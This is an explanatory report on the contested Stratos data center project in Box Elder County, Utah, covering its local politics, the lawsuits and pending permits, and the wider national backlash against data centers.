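O'Leary's other promises are vaguer. He offered the lake "any excess water" without giving an amount, promised heat-capture technology "where feasible," and said he was "prepared to enter into" a conservation agreement. He also kept a "broader expansion area" for advanced manufacturing and defense companies over the next 30 years, so some land outside the data center campus could still become industrial.

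The letters are not a contract, and Adams said there "must be written commitments." He also wrongly assured Utahns that nobody had yet applied for any approvals or permits. The project's backers had filed two water applications that spring and then withdrawn them, and his board had approved the project area. In October, Palandjian said the agreements with the county and MIDA had approval "in substantial form." If the final versions leave out the June promises, O'Leary will be much freer to change his mind.

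O'Leary also admitted that he and Adams had handled the launch badly. "I think the two of us really screwed this up initially," he told the television station ABC4, in an interview that East Idaho News republished as *Kevin O'Leary admits he 'screwed up' initial rollout of Box Elder County* (2026). He had expected people to be excited about a $15 billion investment. He said he should have addressed the environmental concerns from the start, and he took over the project's communications. But in his letter to Adams, he blamed much of the alarm on false information.

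O'Leary also told The Salt Lake Tribune that he had needed time to consult engineers, designers and the project's "five tenants" (Banta, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary to scale back Utah project*). Other reporters that summer found no confirmed tenant. The five could be companies in talks with him that hadn't signed leases.

### The county bans other large data centers

On 10 June the commissioners unanimously approved a 180-day moratorium on new data centers and power plants for them in the unincorporated parts of the county. They wanted time to write rules because the Stratos dispute had exposed gaps in the land-use code, according to KSL's *Box Elder County Commissioners approve data-center moratorium; Stratos project exempt*. The moratorium didn't apply to Stratos. In May the commissioners had transferred land-use authority over the site to MIDA for 50 years, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's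 *Kevin O’Leary-backed data center is still coming for this Utah county* (2026). Iron County, in southwestern Utah, had adopted a similar pause the month before that also covered large solar farms.

The commissioners again heard from the public only after they had voted. Brigette Cottam of Brigham City asked why they were acting now "instead of before, when there could have been a chance to save this place." Dave Hougaard of Honeyville also opposed the data center but admired the commissioners for supporting the landowners' right to sell.

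On 2 December, five days before the moratorium was due to expire, the commissioners replaced it with a permanent ban on large data centers, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*. Companies can still build data centers in suitable zones if they need less than 10 megawatts of power and consume less than 10 acre-feet of water a year, but the companies must follow new guidelines and go through a county review. The first phase of Stratos would have 150 times that much power, and the finished campus would consume nearly 100 times that much water.

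Many ordinary data centers could meet the power limit, so the county now treats them differently from gigantic ones like Stratos. Britschgi's article had blurred that distinction.

The commissioners also zoned all the county's unzoned land, mostly for agriculture, so other developers can no longer build there under the county's minimal rules. The commissioners had feared O'Leary would do that. Commissioner Lee Perry said he wished the county had passed such a law years ago, and that developers "won't be able to just circumvent the system."

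They might still be able to if they work with MIDA, though a future commission would have to consent first. The new rules could also affect Stratos if a court overturned the county's consent. The ban would then block O'Leary's fallback of building without MIDA, unless he could show that he already had a right to build.

### Did the data center decide the primaries?

In the Republican primary on 23 June, Adams lost the nomination for another term in the Senate. Perry lost by 46% to 54%, and his fellow commissioner Boyd Bingham lost by 48% to 52%.

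KSL reported that the dispute over Stratos contributed to both commissioners' defeats. That is very likely, because they had voted for the project seven weeks earlier and the races were close. Perry would have won if a little over 4% of voters had switched to him, and Bingham needed a little over 2%. The data center could have decided both races even if most people voted on other issues.

A poll published two weeks before the primary also suggests the project was a burden for them. Stewardship Utah, an advocacy group, surveyed more than 500 registered voters in the county and found that over 70% opposed the data center. But BEAR helped circulate the poll, The Salt Lake Tribune reported. If that means BEAR helped recruit respondents, the result probably overstates the opposition. The poll also included registered voters of any party, while only registered Republicans could vote in the primary.

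Even if the poll was accurate, many opponents of the project must have voted for the incumbents. If 70% of primary voters opposed Stratos and the other 30% all voted for Perry, he would still have needed the votes of nearly a quarter of the opponents to reach 46%. Some of these opponents may have accepted that he had little choice or, like Hougaard, agreed with him about property rights.

Adams's defeat is harder to explain. He represented Layton, which is south of Box Elder County, so his voters wouldn't live next to the campus. He had also been Senate president since 2019, which gave voters many other reasons to support or oppose him. But his challengers campaigned on the data center and called for changes to MIDA's board, according to The Salt Lake Tribune. Adams's letter to O'Leary suggests he knew the project was unpopular.

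Some of the pressure on Republican politicians came from a Democratic firm behind a Republican-branded campaign, which may have led some voters to think the revolt was coming entirely from within their own party. The firm's involvement makes the results weaker evidence of a spontaneous Republican uprising. But it could only encourage people to vote against the incumbents, and it didn't create the anger at the county's meetings in April and May.

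After the November election, the Senate had a new president, Evan Vickers, who by 20 November was announcing the leadership for the next legislature, according to the Utah Senate. Because legislative leaders help appoint MIDA's board, the change could eventually affect how MIDA handles Stratos. Perry and Bingham will leave office in January. Their successors can refuse to consent to other projects but will inherit the county's 50-year agreement with MIDA.

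### O'Leary's claims about China

O'Leary claimed that protesters had been bused in, and said on Fox News that China was funding protests against American data centers. He also accused specific Utahns of working for the Chinese government.

In July, two of them and their organizations sued O'Leary and Fox News for defamation. Joshua Kanter founded the advocacy group Alliance for a Better Utah, and Gabrielle Finlayson founded the political firm Elevate Strategies. *涉华问题，福克斯道歉，还是被告了* (冯, 2026), a Chinese article relaying Politico's report, says they alleged that O'Leary made such accusations in at least ten appearances and claimed to have evidence from data scientists. They also said that Fox kept inviting him back after they had publicly denied the accusations. *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs claimed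 "significant economic losses, severe emotional distress, and ongoing threats."

By then, O'Leary had retracted the claims after the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote to him, and Fox had apologized. Fox said it had corrected the record on every program where he made the claims and would fight the lawsuit. At the end of June, a Utah senator who had shared O'Leary's claim about "Chinese Communists" also apologized, saying "I was duped."

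To win a defamation case, the plaintiffs generally have to prove that O'Leary made a false statement of fact about them and was at fault for doing so. The law protects opinions and obvious exaggeration. In September, O'Leary and Fox asked the court to dismiss the case because no "reasonable viewer" would have taken his claims as fact (Banta, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary argues no ‘reasonable viewer’ took his Chinese influence claims*). If he did cite data scientists, that argument is weaker, because viewers would have had more reason to think he was reporting a finding. But his lawyers are right that his retraction doesn't prove defamation, because he could have been wrong without being legally at fault.

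In October, Taylor Knuth of Ogden, a former executive director of Alliance for a Better Utah, filed another suit against O'Leary and Fox, according to Huntsman's *Another Utah Resident Sues Kevin O'Leary* (2026). KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims* reported that O'Leary had claimed several opponents of the project were agents for China.

The primary is further evidence that much of the opposition was local. Only registered Republicans who lived in the county could vote in it, and more than half of those who did voted against Perry and Bingham. Britschgi thought opponents were wrong about data centers, but he treated their fears as sincere.

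### Is the project on hold?

At the end of July, The Salt Lake Tribune reported that MIDA was on "pause," while O'Leary said design work was going "full steam ahead." On 1 October, Palandjian told KSL that the project was "not on hold" and that reports of a pause were untrue. He said the company was working on the engineering, gas supply and power plants, and on environmental and economic studies that followed state and MIDA guidelines.

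These statements could both be true, because MIDA could have stopped its own work while the developer continued to design the campus. Palandjian's account is believable, since the project's backers submitted a nearly 200-page water application two weeks later. But designing a campus costs far less than building one, so this doesn't show that O'Leary has found the money for construction.

In the application, the engineers assumed that 400 people would work at each of the 11 data center clusters and 30 at each of the 15 power blocks, KSL reported. That makes 4,850 employees, more than twice the 2,000 permanent jobs that officials had advertised. But the engineers needed the number to estimate the staff's water use, and it doesn't commit anyone to hiring that many people.

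By early December, O'Leary Digital had no approved water right, no publicly known tenant, and no publicly reported application for an air permit. The company still intended to build, and the county's new ban didn't apply to it. Opponents had gotten neither a public vote on the project nor a binding limit on its total power. The limits on other large data centers are much firmer than anything opponents got from O'Leary, so people who live near the county's other empty valleys have gained the most certainty.

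Delay may have hurt the developer more than anything else. If MIDA was right in April that other states were competing for the project, each month without permits makes it harder to attract a tenant. But opponents caused only part of the delay, because the required year of air monitoring would have held up the air permit anyway.

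## Can voters, courts or regulators still stop the project?

Two pending lawsuits could undo the approvals for Stratos, and the developer still needs several permits. As of early December 2026, no ruling in either case was public.

### How a referendum works in Utah

Utah's constitution lets voters demand a vote on a law their county has just passed. The sponsors file an application, and the county attorney decides whether it is the kind of law voters may overturn. If it is, the sponsors collect signatures to put the question on the ballot. In Box Elder County they would have needed 5,422 signatures for each petition, according to KSL's *Box Elder County officials rebuff effort to force ballot questions*. That is about 20 times the number of county residents who had commented on Stratos online before the vote.

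Voters can overturn legislative acts, which make law, but not administrative acts, which apply existing law. A county's decision about what people may build on farmland is legislative, while its staff's check that a barn meets those rules is administrative. Without this distinction, voters could deny a permit to an unpopular neighbor who had met every legal requirement.

In *Carter v. Lehi City* (2012), Utah's Supreme Court gave two signs that an act is legislative. The act creates a generally applicable rule, and the officials who pass it weigh broad policy considerations.

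### The petitions and the county's refusal

On the night of the county's vote, Brenna Williams and other opponents held a "major vent session on Facebook," she told KUER (2026), and by 9 the next morning they were at the clerk's office filling out paperwork. Their group, which became Box Elder Accountability Referendum (BEAR), sought to overturn the county's consent to the project area (Resolution 26-11) and its agreement with MIDA (Resolution 26-12). It couldn't challenge the measures MIDA's board had passed in April, because a county referendum covers only the county's laws.

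County Attorney Stephen Hadfield rejected the applications on 28 May, as BEAR had expected. The sponsors had written in their application that the county would "likely reject" it but that their attorneys saw a "reasonable chance" of persuading a judge, according to Cabrera (2026), in *Box Elder County residents won’t get to vote on data center referendum*.

BEAR appealed to the 1st District Court in Brigham City on 3 June. It accused Hadfield of acting "as counsel loyal to his client, the commission" (Knox, 2026, *Trying to get the Stratos data center on the ballot*). Hadfield was in an awkward position, since he advised the commissioners and also decided whether voters could overturn their decisions. But the court can reach its own view of the law, so this accusation probably won't settle the case.

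The first judge recused himself, and a judge from neighboring Cache County took over. BEAR told its supporters on 29 June that a decision before the November election seemed unlikely (Box Elder Accountability Referendum, 2026, *From the Bear Den*). On 30 July, O'Leary Digital asked the court to dismiss the case, and the county did the same the next day. KSL reported that the case was still unresolved on 1 October. The November election passed without a vote on Stratos.

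A win would now let BEAR start collecting signatures. If BEAR got enough, the county would have to hold a special election, which it expects to cost about $55,000, or put the question on a later ballot.

### Were the votes "administrative"?

The county argues that it "merely agreed" to a request from MIDA and the landowners when it consented to the project area, and that the agreement only sets out negotiated terms on services and revenue. O'Leary Digital argues that both votes "merely implemented existing law," meaning the statute that governs MIDA. KSL's *O'Leary Digital, Box Elder County press court to dismiss data center foes'* quotes both filings.

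BEAR replies that the commissioners made a "discretionary choice." They debated the consequences in public, handed control over land use to MIDA and redirected a large amount of tax revenue. BEAR seems to be right on this point. Staff have to approve a barn that complies with the rules, but neither the county nor the developer has publicly identified a rule that required the commissioners to consent. MIDA's director has since told legislators that the commissioners could have voted no.

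BEAR has a harder time showing that the votes created a generally applicable rule, because both resolutions concern a single project. But Utah's Supreme Court ruled in *Krejci v. Saratoga Springs* (2013) that rezoning a single property is legislative. New zoning applies to anyone who later owns the land, and so does a decision to replace the county's land-use rules with MIDA's.

BEAR also relies on a 2018 decision by the same court, apparently *Baker v. Carlson*, a dispute over the site of a former mall in Holladay, near Salt Lake City. The court found that voters could decide on the new master plan but not on the city's agreement with the developer, because the agreement was administrative. BEAR therefore has a better chance of getting a vote on the consent than on the agreement with MIDA.

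### Is the county's consent "irrevocable"?

The county says the consent is irrevocable under MIDA law even if it was legislative. *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters* (Banta, 2026) describes this as one of the two questions a referendum depends on.

It makes sense to bind later commissioners, because few companies would spend billions of dollars on a campus if the next commission could withdraw the county's consent. It's less clear that the legislature also meant to prevent a referendum that residents requested the morning after the vote.

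Whether voters can still block the county's consent may depend on when it became final. Utah's constitution lets voters demand a vote on a county law before it takes effect. If the consent wasn't final while residents could still petition, a referendum would stop it from taking effect, and there would be nothing to revoke. If it became binding as soon as the commissioners voted, residents could never have petitioned in time. The county can point out that the constitution also lets the legislature set conditions for referendums.

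If the consent is permanent, it is also harder to describe as routine administration. Farrah Pliley of BEAR told KSL that the resolutions were legislative "because they permanently affect governance, taxation, development and the future of Box Elder County."

### What would a successful referendum change?

The result would depend on which resolution voters repealed:

| Voters repeal | Probable result |
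| --- | --- |
| Only the consent | MIDA loses the project area, so the developer loses its tax rebates and its exemption from county land-use rules |
| Only the agreement | MIDA keeps the project area, but the county may lose its payments and conditions |
| Both | The developer would need county approval, with no special tax deal |

The second outcome could leave residents worse off than they are now. A judge could allow one petition and reject the other.

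The county warned that repealing both resolutions would cost it "guaranteed revenue," including $5.4 million a year and eventually $108 million a year. The county overstated this, since the first figure refers to three years of advance payments and the second is a projection. KSL NewsRadio reported that the county's review also found that if the developer built without the resolutions, the county would have to spend about $5.4 million a year on services such as fire and police.

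That fear was reasonable in May, when the land was unzoned. It is much less of a concern now because the county banned large data centers in December, and the ban would apply to the site if MIDA lost control of it. The county has therefore made a successful referendum less risky, though it is opposing a referendum in court.

Williams hoped to renegotiate the taxes "if we can't get rid of Stratos altogether," according to News From The States' *Friday we either print packets or we go to court*. Mark Shepherd, a MIDA board member, thought officials should honor the opponents' wishes if their challenge went ahead, according to KSL's *Data center backer says foes' wishes should be honored*.

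The legislature might not accept a vote against Stratos. After Summit County residents sought a referendum on a development agreement with the company Dakota Pacific, lawmakers passed a state law that allowed the same uses of the land. In August 2025, a judge ruled the opponents' request to advance the referendum moot, according to TownLift's *Judge rules petition to advance Dakota Pacific referendum moot* (2025). Utah Citizens' Counsel warned that a vote against Stratos could also lead to a legal fight over whether state law overrides the result.

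### The constitutional suit against MIDA

On the day BEAR appealed, Alliance for a Better Utah and five unnamed county residents filed a separate suit in the 3rd District Court in Salt Lake City. They want the court to nullify the approvals by MIDA and the county.

They mainly argue that MIDA is an unelected body with powers the Utah Constitution never authorized. The Stratos plan would give MIDA permanent control over land use, taxation, and public health and safety, and residents would have no way to vote it out, according to Alliance for Better Utah's *Better Utah Takes Legal Action Against MIDA* (2026).

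Article VI, section 28 of the constitution best fits this complaint. It bars the legislature from letting a "special commission" levy taxes or perform municipal functions. MIDA has imposed an energy tax at Stratos and will approve building plans there. The court would have to decide whether MIDA counts as a special commission and whether regulating private ranchland outside any city is a municipal function.

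County officials had not responded to the suit by 4 August, according to KSL, and no detailed defense from the state was public by early December. The state could argue that elected officials remained in charge because the legislature created MIDA, the governor and legislative leaders appoint its board, and the county's elected commissioners consented to the project.

It could also cite a 2022 case in which Utah's Supreme Court rejected Salt Lake City's challenge to zoning rules in the law that created the Utah Inland Port Authority, another state development agency. But that ruling may not settle this case, because the port authority law required cities to allow certain uses in their own zoning, while MIDA takes over land-use decisions itself.

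Alliance for a Better Utah responds to the point about consent by quoting the commissioners, who wrote in an op-ed that voting no "would not have stopped the project." This is in tension with BEAR's case, because BEAR needs to show that the commissioners made a real choice, and the Alliance says they felt they had none. Lawyers defending the project can use each argument against the other.

The Alliance also argues that state senators Stuart Adams and Jerry Stevenson couldn't legally serve on MIDA's board because the constitution bars legislators from holding a second public office. A win on this point alone might not stop Stratos, because the board's vote was unanimous and eligible members could vote again.

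The Alliance also alleges that Adams breached his duty to the board by accepting a $135,000 political donation from MIDA contractors days after the county's vote. Adams had already voted for the project when the donation came, so the timing alone doesn't show that it influenced him.

A broad ruling against MIDA would also affect its earlier projects at Hill Air Force Base and Deer Valley, which depend on the same powers. Developers have already built there, and lenders may be relying on the tax revenue. A judge might therefore prefer to cancel only the Stratos approvals or give the legislature time to change the law.

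### Which approvals does the project still need?

The Utah Governor's Office listed the state reviews in May. The table adds the decisions that MIDA and its committee still have to make.

| Approval | Who decides | Main test | Status in early December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change of water right | State engineer | Effect on other water rights and the public welfare | Filed in October, undecided |
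| Air permit | Division of Air Quality | Pollution controls and federal air limits | No application publicly reported |
| Drinking water | Division of Drinking Water | Safe source, certified operators, and pipes separate from cooling and power generation | No application publicly reported |
| Wastewater and other discharges | Division of Water Quality | Protection of surface water and groundwater | No application publicly reported |
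| Master plan for each phase | MIDA's board | MIDA's plan and development standards | No submission publicly reported |
| Site plans | Design review committee | MIDA's development standards | No submission publicly reported |

The Division of Wildlife Resources can recommend ways to reduce harm to animals, but it can't veto the project. The public will have 30 days to comment on a draft air permit and can request a hearing. The design review committee's meetings are open to the public.

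The water decision is the most immediate threat to the developer, because people with older water rights have objected and the applicant must prove its case. O'Leary had said the application would be public by the end of August. When it still hadn't arrived in mid-October, his chief executive, Paul Palandjian, said it "isn't delayed" and that the company had chosen to do more analysis than the state required, according to KSL's *Water permit application for Stratos data center expected to be filed 'shortly'*.

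If the state engineer approves the change, a court challenge is likely, because lawyers from Earthjustice, an environmental law nonprofit, already represent five of the groups that protested. If she refuses, the developer could appeal, design a campus that uses less water, or try to buy a different water right.

The air permit process is more likely to change the equipment than to stop the project. Regulators could require cleaner turbines or better exhaust controls, but they can't reject a plant that meets the legal standards just because most residents oppose it. Still, a developer without a tenant may struggle to afford extra equipment and long reviews.

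Utah's new data center water law, HB 76, will make it easier to check the developer's promises, but it won't block construction. Large data centers must report their projected and actual water use, and the state can fine operators up to $10,000 a day if they ignore a notice to correct their reports. A full year of fines would total $3.65 million, which is very little for a campus that would cost billions.

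### What could the new commissioners reverse?

The successors to Lee Perry and Boyd Bingham will hold two of the commission's three seats from January. They could then change the county's policy, but they probably couldn't cancel Stratos. They can't withdraw the consent if it is irrevocable, and an election doesn't release the county from a contract. If they tried to cancel the agreement, MIDA or the developer could sue.

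They could stop defending the county's position in BEAR's lawsuit. This would help BEAR politically, but O'Leary Digital could keep fighting the case, and the judge would still have to decide what the law allows. They could also hold the developer to the noise and lighting limits and recommend tougher members for the design review committee.

If the final agreements are still unsigned, the new commissioners may have more room to negotiate and could ask O'Leary to put his June promises in writing. Utah Citizens' Counsel suggests that the county could also delay utility connections or add conditions to them, if it still has discretion over them and can document a strain on local services. Those steps would be easier to defend in court than a refusal based only on opposition to the project.

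### What might the legislature do?

The legislature created MIDA and can change its powers. In August, Representative Jason Thompson was seeking to limit the agency's authority over projects, according to headlines collected by Box Elder Accountability Referendum. The same month, The Salt Lake Tribune reported that the state wanted to define a "large data center" in law.

A definition would determine which projects have to follow special rules. If lawmakers set the threshold at 100 megawatts, for example, a company could avoid the rules by proposing a 95-megawatt campus. Stratos would exceed almost any threshold, so the rules matter more to its neighbors than the definition does.

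New limits on MIDA might not apply to Stratos. Utah laws don't apply retroactively unless the legislature says so, and lawmakers may want to avoid a lawsuit from a developer that already has a deal. Lawmakers would have more freedom before O'Leary Digital buys the land and its agreement with MIDA takes effect.

The primary results don't guarantee that lawmakers will act against the project. The challenger who beat Adams was not a "hard no" on Stratos, according to a headline in Box Elder Accountability Referendum's newsletter.

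## Has opposition grown across the country, and why?

Christian Britschgi predicted in May that the backlash against data centers would get worse. By December he was clearly right about public opinion and local laws. Opponents had also stopped far more investment than in 2025, although one of the main counts of disrupted projects fell in the spring. It is harder to tell whether he was right about the cause.

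### The two counts behind the prediction

In Reason, Britschgi cited Heatmap, an energy and climate news site, which found that local opposition had ended 20 proposed data center projects in the first three months of 2026. That was twice the previous quarterly record, set at the end of 2025. He compared this with the 2,788 data centers that the American Edge Project found were planned or under construction, which would increase the national total by 67%.

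The American Edge Project isn't a neutral source. Axios' *America's data center growth hot spots, mapped* (2025) describes it as a pro-tech advocacy group, and the group published the count with a body that represents technology trade associations. Its figures are also high. It found 1,037 data centers planned or under construction in Virginia and Texas alone, while Pew Research Center (2026), using a commercial directory called Data Center Map, counted 754 in the South.

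The 20 projects stopped in a single quarter equal about 0.7% of the 2,788 in the pipeline, but that share understates the opposition's effect because a data center can spend years in planning. At 0.7% a quarter, opponents would stop about 8% of the pipeline over three years. The 2,788 also includes data centers already under construction, which are much harder to stop.

The two counts also use different units, since one project can include many data centers. The Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia would have had up to 37, according to the University of Florida. Its developers gave up after an appeals court ruled against the site's zoning in March. The Gateway is one project, but 37 data centers would be 1.3% of American Edge's pipeline.

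Heatmap's own database provides a better denominator, with 770 planned projects around the start of 2026, 99 of which faced opposition, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Twenty cancellations in one quarter would be 2.6% of those projects. If that quarterly rate continued, about 27% would be canceled over three years. The gap between 8% and 27% shows how much the estimate depends on which projects count as planned, though neither figure is a forecast.

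### Why the trackers disagree

For the same quarter in which Heatmap found 20 cancellations, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, a total that includes delays. If a county postpones a vote for six months and then approves the project, Data Center Watch, a research initiative of the company 10a Labs, can count it, but Heatmap wouldn't. In February the research firm Sightline had only nine canceled projects in its database and said most other troubled projects were facing delays, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

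Robert Bryce, the analyst who also tracks opposition to wind and solar farms, counts government decisions to reject or restrict data centers. He wrote in The Spectator that there had been more than 70 in the first four months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. His count leaves out projects that developers withdrew, but it can include new restrictions that stop no particular project.

A third tracker, the climate company Relae (formerly Carbon Direct), found that community opposition had stopped 16 projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, put the 16 projects' value at $64 billion. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives $130 billion for the same quarter.

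| Tracker | What it counts | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmap | Projects canceled after local opposition | 25 | 20 | – | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed | 48 ($156 billion) | 75 ($130 billion) | 45 ($68 billion) | – |
| Relae | Projects stopped by community opposition | 7 (Q3 only) | – | – | 16 ($64 billion) |

The second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), and the 2025 Data Center Watch figures come from Fortune (2026).

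The drop from 75 projects to 45 is the best evidence against Britschgi's prediction, since it covers the months just before and after he made it. But one quarter can be misleading because delays depend on when councils and courts meet. Even 45 is nearly as many as Data Center Watch found in all of 2025. Heatmap's figures also point to a sharp rise afterward. It estimated that developers lost at least $260 billion in planned investment in the first nine months of 2026. Half of that was in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025.

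Heatmap thinks its dollar total is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. But most of the planned money was never spent. Opponents usually win before a developer has made a physical investment, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). A developer who loses a $2 billion project at that stage might have spent a few million dollars on land options, lawyers and engineers. Some of these projects will reappear in another county.

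Counting projects has the opposite problem, because it gives a small server building the same weight as a giant campus. The 25 projects that opponents stopped in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 GW combined, while Stratos alone is supposed to reach 7.5 GW.

Projects also fail for reasons unrelated to protest. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) cites Financial Times figures showing that 47 large projects had fallen through by October for many reasons, including high interest rates. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein thought only about 35% of planned data centers were feasible. A developer who has run out of money may blame local opposition, or opponents may claim credit for stopping a project that was already failing. This is less of a concern with Relae's 16 cases, because local governments stopped 11 of them through denials or zoning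 bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

### Are cancellations a by-product of the boom?

Britschgi wrote that more cancellations are a "byproduct" of more projects. The number of cancellations depends on how many projects companies propose, what share of them meet organized opposition, and how often the opponents win. If the number of proposals had grown and the other two had stayed the same, he would be right, and each new project would be as likely to survive as before.

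The early figures don't fit that explanation. Heatmap counted two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. For the boom alone to explain the cancellations, proposals would have had to grow more than twelvefold in two years, then double between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. No pipeline count shows anything like that growth. In February, Gittelsohn (2026) reported in *US Data Center Construction Fell Amid Permit and Power Delays* that construction of new data centers had fallen for the first time since 2020.

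Heatmap's series probably exaggerates the increase, because its reporters only began tracking contested projects in the spring of 2025. They would have had to find earlier cases afterward, and could easily have missed a small-town rejection in 2023. But unless they missed a great many, cancellations still grew faster than proposals.

What has happened since the spring is less clear. Construction Dive (2026) found that planned projects increased by 203% between March and August, but much of that increase probably comes from a change of source. Its March figures came from detailed project data and its August figures from a public website. The same comparison shows operating data centers increasing by 124%, which is not believable. If the 203% figure were right, proposals would have grown faster than cancellations, and Britschgi's explanation would fit the recent data well.

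Other evidence suggests that opponents now win often. Heatmap reports that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were canceled. More construction alone can't explain that share, because it covers only projects that had already met opposition.

Still, Britschgi was right that there would be less to oppose without the boom. Miquel Vila, who leads Data Center Watch, told S&P Global that opposition would probably grow as long as the industry kept expanding. The expansion has continued. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* describes the delays and moratoriums as real but "not the whole story". Analysts at Synergy Research Group expect growth to continue despite local resistance and limited power, according to Fierce Network's *AI demand pushes US data center capacity toward a doubling by 2029*.

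Local resistance doesn't always stop a data center. Fortune reported that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began a few weeks after residents voted against it.

### From town halls to Congress

Britschgi thought Bernie Sanders's proposal for a federal moratorium was unlikely to succeed, and Congress had not passed one by early December. But the idea has more support than it did in May. The Alabama Reflector reported in November that several Democrats about to take leading roles in the House were calling for a national moratorium, including Jim McGovern, the party's top member on the Rules Committee. A moratorium would still need Senate approval and either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

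In the first six weeks of 2026, state legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states during the first quarter. Oklahoma's proposal failed. Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on data centers that need 20 megawatts or more, but it didn't become law. Data Center Watch said Maine was one House vote short of the country's first statewide ban.

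Two governors then acted without waiting for new laws. In July, Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, ordered the one-year pause on environmental permits that Reason criticized. By early August, Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, had ordered an audit of data center projects and a statewide pause on connecting them to the grid. The Texas order may matter more because, by American Edge's count, only Virginia has more data centers planned or under construction.

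Pauses like these also make the totals harder to interpret. *Data Center Backlash Brings Thousands of Projects to a Screeching Halt* (Perrotta, 2026) puts the number of affected projects far above any tracker's count of cancellations. That number makes sense only if it includes projects waiting for a state to lift its pause, many of which could still go ahead. Heatmap's $260 billion leaves out some of these stalled projects.

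Many local governments have acted before anyone asked to build. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, lists several:

| Place | Date | Action | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superior, Wisconsin | 16 June | One-year moratorium | Google had proposed a data center in a neighboring Minnesota town |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 30 June | 18-month moratorium | First preemptive moratorium in the state |
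| Harpersville, Alabama | 3 August | Six-month moratorium | Developers had approached nearby towns |
| Independence County, Arkansas | 10 August | Moratorium through 2031 | No proposal; officials cited the water supply |
| Jefferson, Texas | 10 August | Resolution against data centers | Followed Abbott's order |

Most of these measures give officials time to write rules, as the earlier pauses in Utah's Iron and Box Elder counties did, so a moratorium doesn't always mean a place has decided against data centers.

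These measures could eventually make the backlash look smaller than it is. Once a county bans data centers, developers stop proposing them there, so the trackers have no cancellations to count. A fall in cancellations could mean either that people have become less hostile or that developers have stopped proposing projects in hostile places.

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry on nearly all, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Digital Journal's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) reported that voters in dozens of cities had approved restrictions or bans, across political divides. In September, Data Center Watch had counted only 17 measures that had advanced, so either many qualified late or CNBC used a broader definition.

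The results show that opponents can win votes as well as fill meeting rooms. But they don't show how the whole country would vote, because these questions usually reach the ballot in places where people are already angry enough to organize. Residents also give up little by voting for a ban if nobody has offered to build there, while giving up a specific project and its tax revenue would be a harder choice.

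The evidence from candidate races is weaker. Two of the Utah commissioners who approved Stratos lost their primaries, and Fortune reported that opposition to data centers had helped Democrats win races in Virginia and Georgia in November 2025. But Data Center Watch found little evidence before the 2026 midterms that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections.

### What people tell pollsters

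Heatmap's polling in 2025 found the public roughly evenly divided on whether they would accept a data center near them. Heatmap's *Data Centers Are the New NIMBY Battleground* reported that fewer than half of Americans would ever support one, and that data centers were less popular than any form of renewable energy. About nine months later, a majority said they would "strongly" oppose one near their home, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*. Fortune (2026) put total opposition at seven in 10 in the June poll.

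Heatmap sells developers information about local opposition, so it benefits if they take the problem seriously. But Gallup, which has no such business, published nearly the same result in May. BGR's *A Huge Number Of Data Centers Are Set To Be Built* reports Gallup's finding that 71% of American adults oppose a data center near their homes.

TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* cites a lower number, with 59% opposed to a data center in their "community." The wording may explain part of the gap, since people asked about a data center near their home may picture it closer than people asked about one in their community. Differences in the sample or in how the pollster treated undecided people could also contribute. Both polls found a clear majority opposed.

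None of these questions is about whether the country should stop building data centers. Someone could oppose one nearby and still want more of them elsewhere, so the 71% figure for local opposition doesn't measure support for Sanders's moratorium.

Polling has found that conservative Republicans oppose local data centers more than moderate Republicans do, although conservatives are generally more protective of property rights and more skeptical of regulation. One possible reason is that most new data centers are coming to rural areas, according to Pew, and rural areas tend to be conservative. Another is that many conservatives distrust large technology companies, and some see the tax deals as favoritism. Fortune (2025) quoted Kerwin Olson, who runs an Indiana consumer and environmental group, as saying that people "realize they're getting duped."

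Opponents mentioned water in more than 40% of the contested projects in Heatmap's records, followed by energy use, electricity prices and noise, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. People also talk about losing farmland or a way of life, both common complaints about solar farms too.

These may not be people's only reasons, or even their main ones. A zoning board can reject a data center because of noise or water, but usually not because residents dislike AI. Residents who want to block one therefore have good reason to talk about water, even if they are angrier about AI. Their worry about water can still be sincere, but public hearings are a poor guide to which worry matters most to them.

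### Which explanation fits?

NIMBY sentiment explains why people object to data centers near them, but not why opposition rose so quickly, since people presumably cared about their neighborhoods just as much in 2025. Britschgi could reply that more people now face an actual proposal, though most people in the national polls have no data center planned next door, which weakens that explanation. Some preemptive bans do fit his account, such as the one in Superior, where Google wanted to build just across the state line.

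His other explanation, a general fear of technology, fits poorly in places where people are used to data centers. Loudoun County has paused new approvals, but its residents are unlikely to fear data centers as something unfamiliar. They may think they already have enough of them.

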